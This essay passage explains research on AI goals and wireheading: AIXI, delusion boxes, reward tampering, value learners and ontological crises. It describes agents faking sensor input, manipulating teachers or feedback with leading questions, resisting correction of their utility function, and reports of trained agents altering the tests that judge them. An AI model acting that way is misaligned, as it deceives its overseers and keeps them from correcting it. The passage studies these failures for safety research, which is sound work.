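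Boris's machine life is also much more pleasant than his real one, so someone could think that reality matters and still advise him to plug in because pleasure matters more. Rowland therefore rewrote the story to make Boris equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three chose the real life for him. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

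Rowland did not let people answer "makes no difference", which is what a hedonist should say, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this omission as serious enough to undermine the study. Rowland's defence is that people also had to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People without a preference would also have split about evenly between the two boxes. This defence seems reasonable to me, but when pleasure is equal, even someone who is nearly certain that only pleasure matters should choose reality in case they are wrong, since they lose no pleasure by doing so. Rowland's result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but very little evidence of how much.

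The philosopher Basil Smith objected that people who stay in De Brigard's machine may not be biased, since leaving would mean losing particular friends and places they value. Weijers tested this idea by asking American adults recruited online to consider a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences and enhanced copies of their favourite people. Of 140 people, 42% thought they should accept. When the story added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, 68% of 101 people thought so.

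Weijers concludes that relationships matter more than reality does. This may be right, but in the second story the real people are unavailable whichever option one chooses. Choosing a substitute for them therefore does not show that one would prefer it to them, just as keeping a recording of his late wife's voice does not show that a widower would have preferred the recording to her.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the experience machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so someone who cares about contact with reality has less reason to refuse it. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank, and the numbers don't separate the two explanations.

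Philosophers mostly side with Nozick. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* from 2020, 77% of 1,642 respondents accepted or leaned towards not entering the machine, and 13% towards entering. But philosophers may not be much better judges than other people. A study by Guido Löhr found that they gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the story and were only slightly more consistent than non-philosophers. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes much of the reluctance to enter to status quo bias and risk aversion.

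A hedonist can reply that people refuse because the thought of living in a tank makes them unhappy now, and that may well be part of their motive. But the thought of being deceived is painful mainly to people who already care whether they are deceived, so the reply assumes the kind of want it was supposed to explain away. The experiments give little reason to doubt that people have such wants, though they leave it uncertain how strong the wants are and how many people would act on them if it meant giving up a lot.

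### The names of three things

Suppose someone has lived in the machine since birth and wants her friends to be happy. Her friends are presumably the people she has met in the machine, not strangers outside the laboratory. David Chalmers has argued that a lifelong resident's ordinary beliefs would be about simulated things and would mostly be true, so her belief about the milk in the fridge would be about simulated milk in a simulated fridge. If so, some of De Brigard's students may have chosen to stay in order to keep the things their wants had always been about. The claim that wants reach past experience therefore doesn't settle what they reach, or how anything in a person's head comes to be about one thing and not another.

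Hilary Putnam argued in the late 1970s, and at greatest length in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), that getting the facts right does not settle what words refer to. We can illustrate his *permutation argument* with a world that contains only a cup, a table and a floor, and in which the only relation is resting directly on something. The cup rests on the table and the table rests on the floor. We can then give each name to a different object and reinterpret the relation to match.

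| Expression | Usual assignment | Reshuffled assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "the cup" | the cup | the table |
| "the table" | the table | the floor |
| "the floor" | the floor | the cup |
| "is on" | cup–table, table–floor | table–floor, floor–cup |

"The cup is on the table" is still true, because "the cup" now names the table, "the table" names the floor, and the pair table–floor is on the new list. "The cup is on the floor" is still false, because table–cup isn't on the list. Of the nine sentences of this form, the same two are true as before. More complicated sentences also keep their truth values. "Something has nothing on it" was true because of the cup and is now true because of the table. There are six ways to assign three names to three objects, and 3,628,800 ways to assign ten names to ten objects. Each assignment works equally well as long as one adjusts the relation to match.

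Moving objects around doesn't reveal the switch, because we can define the new relation by a rule instead of a list. Two objects stand in the new relation exactly when the objects whose names they took over stand in the old one. If somebody puts the cup on the floor, "the cup is on the floor" becomes true under both assignments. Putnam reinterprets "cat" and "mat" in the sentence "A cat is on a mat" so that in the actual world they refer to cherries and trees, and the sentence still has the same truth value in every possible world. He concludes that fixing the truth value of every whole sentence in every possible world would not fix what the words refer to.

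This is a smaller problem for an agent's goals than it might seem, because an agent whose goal is "the cup is on the floor" succeeds in exactly the same states under either assignment and so has no reason to act differently. A utility function that depends only on which sentences are true in each state also gives every state the same score under either assignment.

The difficulty is greater if we know only that the agent's model fits what has happened so far. Putnam's related *model-theoretic argument*, published in "Realism and Reason" (1977) and "Models and Reality" (1980), concerns an ideal theory, one that is consistent and agrees with every possible observation. He argues that, given enough objects, there is always some way to match its words to things in the world that makes the whole theory true. Two such matchings can agree on every observation and still differ about things nobody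 observes. On the nine-cell floor, "the number of clean cells" had at least four readings that agreed until something knocked the camera askew. A model that had predicted perfectly until then would have fitted all four.

### Causes and natural kinds

The obvious answer to Putnam is that cups cause people to say "cup" and tables generally don't. Saul Kripke had defended this kind of *causal theory of reference* in lectures in 1970. On his account, somebody names a thing, other people pick up the name from them, and the name keeps referring to that thing even if most of what people later believe about it is false. Putnam himself had contributed the best-known example in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). He imagines a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. Before anybody knew chemistry,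 a person on Earth and their double on the other planet could have had exactly the same thoughts, but "water" referred to H₂O for one and to XYZ for the other.

If the causal theory is correct, reading an agent's world model is not enough to find out what its goal is about. Two cleaning robots with the same nine bits in memory, on two different floors, have goals about different floors, and finding out which floor each goal is about requires tracing the wiring. But the fifth bit has several causes. Dirt on the middle cell changes the light that reaches the camera, the light changes a signal, and the signal changes the bit. If the bit refers to the dirt, the robot has a goal about the floor, and if it refers to the signal, the robot is one of those agents that score their own inputs. A causal theory needs a further rule to determine which cause is the referent.

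Putnam's more radical answer to the causal theory was that "causes" is also a word, so the reshuffling applies to it too. "Cups cause people to say 'cup'" is still true under the new assignment, because "cups" now refers to tables and "causes" refers to some other relation that tables do bear to people's saying "cup". He concluded that a causal account of reference is just more theory, and needs interpreting like the rest.

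David Lewis replied in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that this misunderstands the causal theorist, who proposes that causation itself fixes reference, whether or not anyone has a sentence about causation. Putnam thought this assumed that "causation" already picks out one relation, which was the point in dispute. Lewis's argument seems stronger to me, at least for robots, because the wire from the camera to the fifth bit carries its signal even if nobody has a word for it.

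Lewis proposed a different solution, which he credited to G. H. Merrill. He called a property *natural* if it marks a real similarity between things, as mass and electric charge do. Other properties group things arbitrarily, like the property of being either a cherry or a Tuesday. Naturalness comes in degrees, and roughly, a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties. On Lewis's view, the right interpretation of someone's words is the one that best combines making most of their beliefs true with assigning natural referents where possible. Both assignments make the same sentences true in the three-object world. But ordinary "on" can be defined by contact and support, while the definition of the reshuffled relation has to mention the cup, the table and the floor individually and then swap them. The ordinary relation is therefore more natural,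 which makes it the more *eligible* referent.

If an agent's model fits the world well, the model's terms will tend to refer to real divisions in the world, and the agent's goal can have a definite object even if parts of the model are wrong. The goal can also be about something the agent doesn't fully understand, just as people wanted water before they knew its chemical composition.

But many things people want are not very natural in Lewis's sense. A definition of "clean" in the language of physics would be extremely long, and a definition of the counter's electrical state would probably be shorter. Naturalness by itself might therefore favour the counter, and only the rest of the robot's model, about dust, brushes and muddy shoes, would make the floor the referent. Lewis also gives no procedure for measuring naturalness, although later work on natural latents looks for a statistical test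 of a related idea.

Putnam still thought that words refer to things, but he rejected the demand for an account of reference from what he called a God's Eye point of view, outside every way of describing the world. Within our own language "cup" refers to cups, and he thought there was no further question to answer. Applied to an agent, this position would mean that there is no fact, independent of every description, about what the agent's goal refers to. Putnam gave up much of the position in the 1990s.

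A designer would still want to know whether the robot's "clean" matches their own, and they can learn a good deal about this even if Putnam is right. They can turn the camera by one cell, put dirt where it no longer points, and see where the robot goes. This separates two of the four readings, but separating the others requires a different test.

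## Reward signals and goals beyond the senses (from 2005)

Turning the camera to see where the robot goes is a useful test only if the robot can't also turn the camera. The counter has the same weakness, since the robot can drive into it. The assumption of an outside evaluator rules out such interference. The purest example of an agent that depends on this assumption is AIXI, an ideal learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described most fully in a 2005 book.

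### A sum of rewards

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the definition of AIXI into one line. The agent and its environment take turns for m cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment sends back an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is a number. AIXI chooses its action in cycle k by the rule

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

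where the brackets after each "max" and "Σ" show what varies.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis about the environment. Given the actions a₁ to aₘ, it prints the observations and rewards the agent would receive. The last sum includes only the programs that print exactly the sequence under consideration, which includes the agent's actual past. Each program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. If only two programs fit everything so far, and they are 10 and 12 bits long, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, which gives the shorter one a probability of 80%. AIXI learns by permanently excluding any program that gets even one observation wrong.

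The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last cycle. Each Σ to their left averages over what the environment might send back, and each "max" picks the best action available at that point. The two alternate because the agent sees each result before acting again. The "arg max" returns the action that begins the best plan.

There are infinitely many programs to consider, and no computer can evaluate the rule exactly. *From AGI to ASI* nevertheless still uses AIXI as a theoretical limit: *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound of a formal measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. (Whether AIXI could cope with an environment that contains AIXI is a separate question, about containment.)

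Only the rewards appear inside the square brackets, so observations matter to AIXI only as evidence about later rewards. A program q might simulate a whole room with fruit in it, but the rule uses only what the program prints. If one program simulates the room and another plays back recordings, and both print the same things whatever the agent does, AIXI's choice doesn't depend on which of them is true. *Universal agents and utility functions* compares AIXI to someone who tries to raise the bars on a screen and can't connect them to any pattern in the environment.

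An agent like this has a reason to act on the reward signal directly. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected to eat because they could activate a wire to the pleasure centres of their own brains. According to a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum, Yudkowsky had argued well before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users meant to train it to do.

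Hutter briefly considers whether a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain would take drugs, in the sense of hacking its own reward system. The robot's rewards come partly from its battery level and partly from a teacher. He thinks it probably wouldn't, because the hacking would kill it and its long-term reward would be small. But he also lists manipulating or threatening the teacher among the things it might do. His argument against hacking assumes that it is deadly, so a robot that could safely hold its reward at the maximum would not have this reason to abstain.

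### An apricot on a plate

Arbital's *Environmental goals* gives a smaller example, in which a designer wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a camera image of the room, and a person watching the plate presses a button to send a reward when they see an apricot there. This works as long as the reward arrives exactly when there is an apricot on the plate. But the agent might fool the observer with a fake apricot, get hold of the button, change how the button affects its input, or take over the input itself.

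Suppose that the plate starts each round empty and the agent has time for one of two actions.

| Action | Chance of receiving the reward | Chance of a real apricot |
|---|---|---|
| Put an apricot on the plate | 80% | 80% |
| Alter the sensor | 99% | 0% |

If the reward is worth 1, the expected reward is 0.80 for the apricot and 0.99 for altering the sensor, so a reward maximizer alters the sensor, even if it knows that the plate is empty. It would still do so if practice raised its success with apricots to 98%. If it had time for both actions and their chances of failure were independent, the expected reward from doing both would be 0.998, and the apricot would be a backup for the 1% of rounds in which the sensor trick fails.

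Punishing an agent for tampering with its reward signal may not work, because the punishment also has to reach the agent through a channel that it may be able to alter. Under Arbital's conditions for a solution, if a second signal reports interference with the first, the agent must at some point become able to interfere with the second as well. Training can also hide the problem. In Arbital's toy example, the designer at first limits the agent to a narrow range of actions in which it can get reward only by producing apricots as intended. The agent does so, but its record doesn't show what it will do when the range widens.

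Arbital distinguishes two kinds of solution. One trains the agent not to interfere with its reward, and the other directs its goal at the apricot as the hidden cause of what it senses. Yudkowsky suggests there that the resulting agents would behave differently if somebody else started tampering with the button. An agent that had learned only to avoid its own interference might have no reason to mind, whereas an agent with a goal about apricots should keep putting them on the plate.

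### Agents with a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau described this kind of tampering in a general form. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the environment. Everything the agent observes passes through the box, which at first changes nothing. Part of each action is a small program that determines how the box alters the observations. Ring and Orseau then asked which of four ideal agents, all modelled on AIXI, would use the box.

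| Agent | What earns utility | Use of the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward number in each observation | sets the number to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | observations that match a goal, the sooner the better | produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | each correct prediction of the next observation | produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | a history that was improbable beforehand, since it rules out more hypotheses | does not use it consistently |

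The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box, if it hasn't already, once its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects from honest work. With r̄ = 0.8, as in the apricot case, the threshold is about 83%. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident as necessary. A goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If faking success takes two steps and real success takes seven, a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, is enough.

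The knowledge-seeking agent keeps observing the real world because observations that it programmed itself can't teach it much. This doesn't help with the apricot, though, because the agent values apricots only as a source of surprises. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they see.

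In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent can in effect die. They argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves the same as an agent whose only task is to survive. The box guarantees it full reward as long as its code stays intact, so its only remaining goal is to protect that code. An agent with a permanent maximum reward is therefore not necessarily harmless. Ring and Orseau call their results statements and arguments, not theorems, and the equivalence holds in a special case where only one replacement for the agent's code is possible.

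### Judging plans by the present rule

Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that receive no reward. The designer gives an *observation-utility agent* a utility function over histories of actions and observations, and the agent applies this function to the futures it predicts. Demski explains the advantage in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. A reward maximizer predicts what its scoring subsystem will output later and tries to raise that output. An observation-utility agent uses the subsystem as it is now to assess its plans, so it gains nothing by interfering with the subsystem's later output.

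Suppose the agent's rule gives 1 for an image of an apricot on the plate, and the agent considers rewriting the rule so that any image counts. It predicts that it would then see an empty plate, which scores 0 under the present rule. Putting a real apricot on the plate scores 0.8, so the agent does that instead. But if it could hold a photograph of an apricot in front of the lens, with a 99% chance that the image looks right, that plan would score 0.99 under the present rule. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which has a utility function over observations, used the delusion box for the same reason.

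Dewey's utility function can also depend on actions, so the designer could assign a utility of 0 to any history in which the agent picks up a photograph and holds it to the lens. The designer would then need similar clauses for wax fruit, mirrors and edited video files. Demski makes this point about a system that learns from examples to recognize a finished bridge. Its trainers can add examples of someone putting a television in front of the camera and label them as failures, but they can't foresee every trick a more capable system will find.

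Dewey also described *value learners*, which are uncertain what their utility function should be and treat their experience as evidence about it. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that must deliver a sandwich to a customer who may be at home or at work. For each possible future, the drone averages the candidate utility functions, weighting each by its probability given the observations in that future.

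This works well if the drone can't influence the evidence. Suppose it reaches the home address 90% of the time and the office 60% of the time, and can ask the customer where to go. A neutral question will bring the answer "office" with probability 0.8, so the drone's expected score is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. A leading question will always bring the answer "home", which raises the expected score to 0.9. If the drone's rule for updating takes answers at face value, it will ask the leading question even when the customer is in the office. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes the general danger that when an agent maximizes its reward function while still learning it, the person's feedback becomes a target of optimization. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading. The easy problem is the reward maximizer's incentive to hack whatever feeds it rewards.

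A better updating rule would give little weight to answers the drone had prompted, but someone would then have to specify which answers count as honest evidence. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, discusses the extreme case of a system that changes the people it is supposed to serve so that they are easier to satisfy. He proposes judging outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time, so that altering people later doesn't alter the standard. The system still has to learn that standard correctly.

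### Utility over a learned model

The photograph trick works because the utility function takes images as its input. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Bill Hibbard proposed that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then compute utility from the state of that model. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy, and he does not want a delusion that would give him a false idea of how they are. A film deceives his eyes, but he knows it is a film, so it changes only his model of a make-believe world.

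Hibbard gives an example environment with three variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. At every step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, but there is a 1% chance that this result is flipped. The agent normally observes s and v, but never r. It can also switch on a delusion box, which replaces both observations with values the agent chooses. The agent also makes a guess, and earns 1 whenever the guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed".

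During training, the agent watches the two observations pass through a cycle of seven patterns. Two variables with only four combinations can't represent a position in a cycle of seven, so the agent infers a third. It can then predict r. If it used the delusion box, it would lose track of the cycle. The chance that the cycle has run undisturbed falls to about 90% after ten steps and 50% after 69. An agent that can't see the cycle guesses worse, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

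An agent that wants a variable in its model to have the right value generally needs good information. But Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent that had learned the model could stop observing without any loss. The apricot agent has a more direct reason to leave the camera alone. Its model predicts that putting a photograph in front of the lens would leave the plate empty, so that plan scores 0, compared with 0.8 for actually doing the task. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about utility functions that depend only on the state of the environment behind the delusion, though they add that Hibbard considers his own functions different in spirit.

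Hibbard offers examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. The agent's designer has to describe the goal before the model exists, for instance as "John Smith is healthy", and rely on the description to match something in the model later. If nothing matches, or several things do, the agent fails or keeps searching. The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard also notes that r in the agent's utility formula refers to the variable in the agent's model, not the one in the actual environment, so the agent has a goal about the world only if that part of its model represents the right part of the world.

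Others soon treated the matter as more settled than this. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reinforcement learners aside in a footnote and considers only systems with a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs", citing Dewey and Hibbard. Neither had explained how to make a learned model contain the intended state of affairs, or how to find it in the model.

### Learning which part of the model counts

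Demski considers the natural way to find it, which he calls model-utility learning. The system learns a model of the world only to predict well. Separately, it learns from labelled examples which states of the model count as success. If the examples are of people building bridges, the system might reasonably reject a new way of fooling its camera because no bridge gets built. When the model changes, the system can use the same examples to relearn which states count as success.

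The trouble is that the model includes the people who labelled the examples. Suppose they label 1,000 scenes and make ten mistakes. The hypothesis "a bridge is being built here" agrees with 990 labels. The hypothesis "people recorded this scene for training and labelled it as bridge-building" agrees with all 1,000. Even if nobody makes a mistake, the two hypotheses fit the labels equally well. Further examples can't refute the second, because it matches whatever label people give.

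One reader asked whether this was ordinary overfitting, as when a system trained to play the piano in a green room learns to treat the green room as necessary for playing. It differs because a trainer can move the piano to another room but cannot provide labelled examples without a labelling process. A strong preference for simple hypotheses may help, since the wrong hypothesis has to describe the labelling as well. But a good model will already describe the labelling, so the added complexity may be small, and every mistaken label is evidence for the wrong hypothesis.

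Demski tentatively proposes asking people about scenes in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything, so that the two hypotheses give different answers. People would have to understand the scenes that the system constructs from its own model, which may contain nothing they recognize. Demski calls the aim of all these proposals "stable pointers to value", meaning a way of directing an agent at what people want that keeps working as the agent becomes more capable. The part of the task that concerns goals stated over a model's own variables later became known as the pointers problem.

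### What the agent can tamper with

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, drop the dualistic assumption by letting the agent's decision rule at the next step depend on its current rule, its action and the state of the world. An agent can then evaluate a rule by predicting what will happen if it adopts the rule now, including any later damage to the rule, or by assuming that the rule will stay in force forever. An agent that assumes this may fail to avoid an accident that rewrites its rule, because its predictions leave out such accidents.

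They also define misalignment as the expected absolute difference between the agent's utility and the designer's, after rescaling both to have the same average and spread. The expectation is taken over the histories that the agent's behaviour actually produces. If the agent holds up a photograph, its own utility is high and the designer's is low, so misalignment grows. The definition is useful for comparing designs once the designer's utility function over whole sequences of world states exists, but it takes complete states for granted.

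A successor, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised until 2021), uses diagrams of causes and effects to find when an agent has a reason to tamper. It separates tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information into a score, from tampering with the information itself. In the apricot case, rewriting the rule is the first kind and using the photograph is the second. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe the remedy for the first kind, *current-RF optimization*, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent evaluates future outcomes with the reward function it has now, which is close to Dewey's idea. This doesn't stop the agent from feeding that function a photograph, so the second kind needs a separate design principle.

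Hibbard proved that, under fairly standard assumptions, an agent that could change its own utility function would choose not to. This can be a drawback if the designer has written the wrong function and wants to correct it, because an agent that foresees the correction may have a reason to prevent it, much as it would resist tampering by anyone else.

### What the reward stood for

So far, the designer has had to say what the goal refers to. An agent might instead work this out by treating rewards as evidence about what its designer wants. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that this evidence is ambiguous in a way that favours tampering. When someone gives the agent a large reward because something about the world is satisfactory, the agent has to determine what that something is. It may conclude that people are satisfied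 when the reward is sent, whatever else is happening in the world, and Cohen and colleagues point out that no observation can refute this.

In the apricot case, one hypothesis is that the agent earns 1 when there is an apricot on the plate, and the other is that it earns 1 when the number 1 arrives. Both predict the same earnings when the sensor is accurate, but the agent can compare them by altering the sensor once. If the number 1 arrives while the plate is empty, and the agent counts what it receives as its earnings, the apricot hypothesis is false. No similar experiment could refute the other hypothesis, because earnings counted this way always equal the number that arrives.

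The experiment also takes only one round. Suppose the agent has 100 rounds left and gives the number hypothesis a probability of only 5%. If it puts out apricots every time, it expects to earn 80 on either hypothesis. If it tries the sensor first, it expects about 99 when the number is what counts, and 79.2 from the remaining 99 rounds when it isn't. The average is 0.05 × 99 + 0.95 × 79.2 ≈ 80.2, slightly more than 80. An agent that cared only about the present round would compare 0.05 × 0.99 with 0.8 and put out the apricot. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss shortsightedness as a remedy, along with imitating people and avoiding risk, though they have concerns about all of them.

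A designer can try to block the argument by making the agent treat the number only as evidence of what it has earned. A 1 that arrives after the agent has altered the sensor would then not be evidence about apricots. This seems right but incomplete, because the agent needs to know which evidence is unreliable, and it can't learn this from the rewards alone.

### The stamp collector

Someone might conclude that the search is hopeless, because an agent has no direct access to apricots. It has only its inputs and the picture of the world it builds from them, so perhaps the most it can ever do is improve that picture. Many people believe something similar about humans, that they care only about their own feelings.

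AI alignment researcher Nate Soares answers this with a story about a robot that collects stamps. Some naive philosophers learn that the robot uses an internal model to choose its actions. They conclude that it can't really be collecting stamps, since its inventory is outside its head, and must be maximizing a stamp counter in its memory. Soares replies that the robot's program has no better access to the counter than to the inventory. There is no little person inside who can touch the memory but not the stamps, and both are physical things that the program affects by acting. The program predicts how many stamps each action would lead to and takes the action with the highest prediction.

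Soares then describes a test in which someone offers the robot a choice between getting one stamp and getting none but having ten added to its counter. The robot takes the stamp. The philosophers answer that refusing to let anyone tamper with the counter must itself be worth more than ten to the robot, on some further internal scale. They can always add another scale, but then nothing the robot does could count against their theory. Soares concedes that someone could build a robot that does maximize its counter. That robot would choose differently, so it is false that agents in general can only optimize their own picture.

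The robot in the test can't change the model it uses to choose, but an embedded agent often can. Suppose the robot has ten stamps and could rewrite its memory to record 100. It chooses with its present model, which predicts 11 stamps if it takes another one and ten if it rewrites its memory, so it takes the stamp. It should even guard its memory, because if it later had a false record of 100, it might throw stamps away to make room. The reply therefore covers deliberate changes to the model, as long as the robot can foresee their effects.

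If the robot's model treats memory as something that only observation can change, it will not predict that a magnet near its casing alters the record. It may happen to pass the magnet, find 100 stamps in its records and conclude that magnets produce stamps. It would then seek out magnets, just as the agent in the tomato world might step into the bucket because it mistook the bucket for a sprinkler. The robot's goal may still be about stamps and its beliefs may be wrong, even though its behaviour looks like wireheading from outside. In that case, a better model would correct its behaviour, whereas a robot with a goal about the counter would use a better model to raise the counter more effectively.

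Soares also stipulates that the robot's model represents the inventory. If the robot had to learn this part of the model from a sensor, the variable might represent either the stamps or the sensor's report of them, and everything in the robot's past could fit both. A robot whose variable represented the report would follow the same procedure as the robot in the story, but it would predict more "stamps" from a photograph of an album and choose the photograph. So the reply shows that an agent can have a goal about things outside its head, but whether a particular agent has one depends on what its model's variables refer to.

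In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported that trained agents had altered the tests or scoring programs used to judge their work. Real systems can therefore sometimes tamper with their evaluators, but the reason is harder to establish. An agent might edit a test because it aims at a high score, because it takes passing the test to be the task, or because training strengthened a habit of doing whatever made tests pass. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that aim at reward. Distinguishing these explanations would require observing what an agent does when getting a high score and finishing the task require different actions. Even then, a mistaken belief about the scorer could look like a goal.

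## When the agent's picture of the world changes (from 2011)

In Soares's story, a better model would stop the robot from chasing magnets, provided that model still contains stamps. A model of ink, paper fibres and gum might predict what happens to the album more accurately without containing anything the robot's goal mentions. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, introduced the phrase *ontological crisis* for cases where an agent upgrades or replaces its ontology and its original goal may not be well defined in the new one. Until the agent resolves the crisis, it can't score the futures it predicts, so it can't plan.

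De Blanc's first example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them. A goal about the agent's own inputs, like AIXI's, would still work after the switch because the list of possible inputs stays the same. But de Blanc rejects this solution because the inputs are only a proxy for the state of the region.

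### The long corridor

De Blanc looks for a systematic way to translate the goal. In his setting, a model is a finite list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state determines the probability of each sensor reading. A programmer has given a utility to every state of the old model, but the agent now believes the new model.

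The translation is a map, φ, from the new model to the old. For each new state s, it spreads a probability of 1 over the old states r that might correspond to s. The new state's utility is the average

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r),

where U₀ is the old utility function and the sum runs over the old states.

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map in the opposite direction and looks for the pair that best allows each model to simulate the other. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of moving left there, and translating that result back should give something close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold for every other action and when the models swap roles, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match. De Blanc measures each difference by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability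 distributions are the same and grows as one becomes a worse approximation to the other. A computer search then adjusts both maps to make the total divergence as small as possible.

He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs of the search follows.

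| Cell in the new corridor | Corresponding old cell | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc grants that stopping one cell short might be barely defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought.

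If the goal had been to stand in the old cell 2, the new cell 2 would score 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. That 0.5 doesn't measure uncertainty about the agent's position, since it would be the same if the agent knew exactly where it was standing. Translating a state into the other model and back is also less reliable than de Blanc's description of the result as close to perfect suggests. The middle cell comes back as itself only 28% of the time and otherwise almost always as one of its neighbours. The search also found several *local optima*, pairs of maps that no small adjustment improves, so an agent that stopped at a worse one might adopt a different goal.

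De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also requires both models to have the same actions and sensor readings, so it can't be used when the robot on the nine-cell floor gets a better camera. He tests the method only on the corridor, not on temperature, where the new model differs from the old one in much more than length.

### A machine that makes diamonds

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers a goal that seems too precise to have this trouble. The task is to specify a *diamond maximizer*, an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. To isolate the difficulty, the article assumes that the agent has unlimited computing power, is safely outside its environment and faces no other agents like it.

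Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They let the agent consider only universes built from indivisible atoms. The agent's model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts every 6 bonded to exactly four other 6s, which it can do for any future the agent considers.

Then experiments reveal that atoms have nuclei. The commonsense response would be for the agent to conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and to count those from now on. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and reports no known formula for it. The agent just described can't do it, because all its hypotheses are about indivisible atoms. The simplest one that still fits the experiments is that a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling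 what the agent's camera shows. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what actions it would take.

Arbital points out that it would behave just like an agent that believed in nuclei but cared only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon. Suppose such an agent assigns nuclear physics a probability of 99.9%. Every action scores 0 in a nuclear universe, so its choices depend entirely on the remaining 0.1%. It has no reason to build a factory for ordinary diamonds.

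An agent that can rebind its goal must still decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 is diamond. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds but is heavier, and half of any quantity decays into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. The old goal doesn't settle the question because its writers didn't know about neutrons. De Blanc's method, if anyone could run it on models of this size, would probably match carbon-14 to carbon because the two behave alike over short periods, but the designer might disagree. Arbital compares the question with whether a chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters to us. We can know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about it.

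In quantum field theory, neither atoms nor protons are basic. A carbon atom is a lasting pattern in several fields, and the electrons in a diamond are spread across the crystal rather than belonging to particular atoms. Someone has to choose where one atom stops and how strong a bond must be to count. The fields may not be basic either, so a designer who wrote the goal in terms of today's physics could be making the same mistake as the one who wrote it in terms of atoms.

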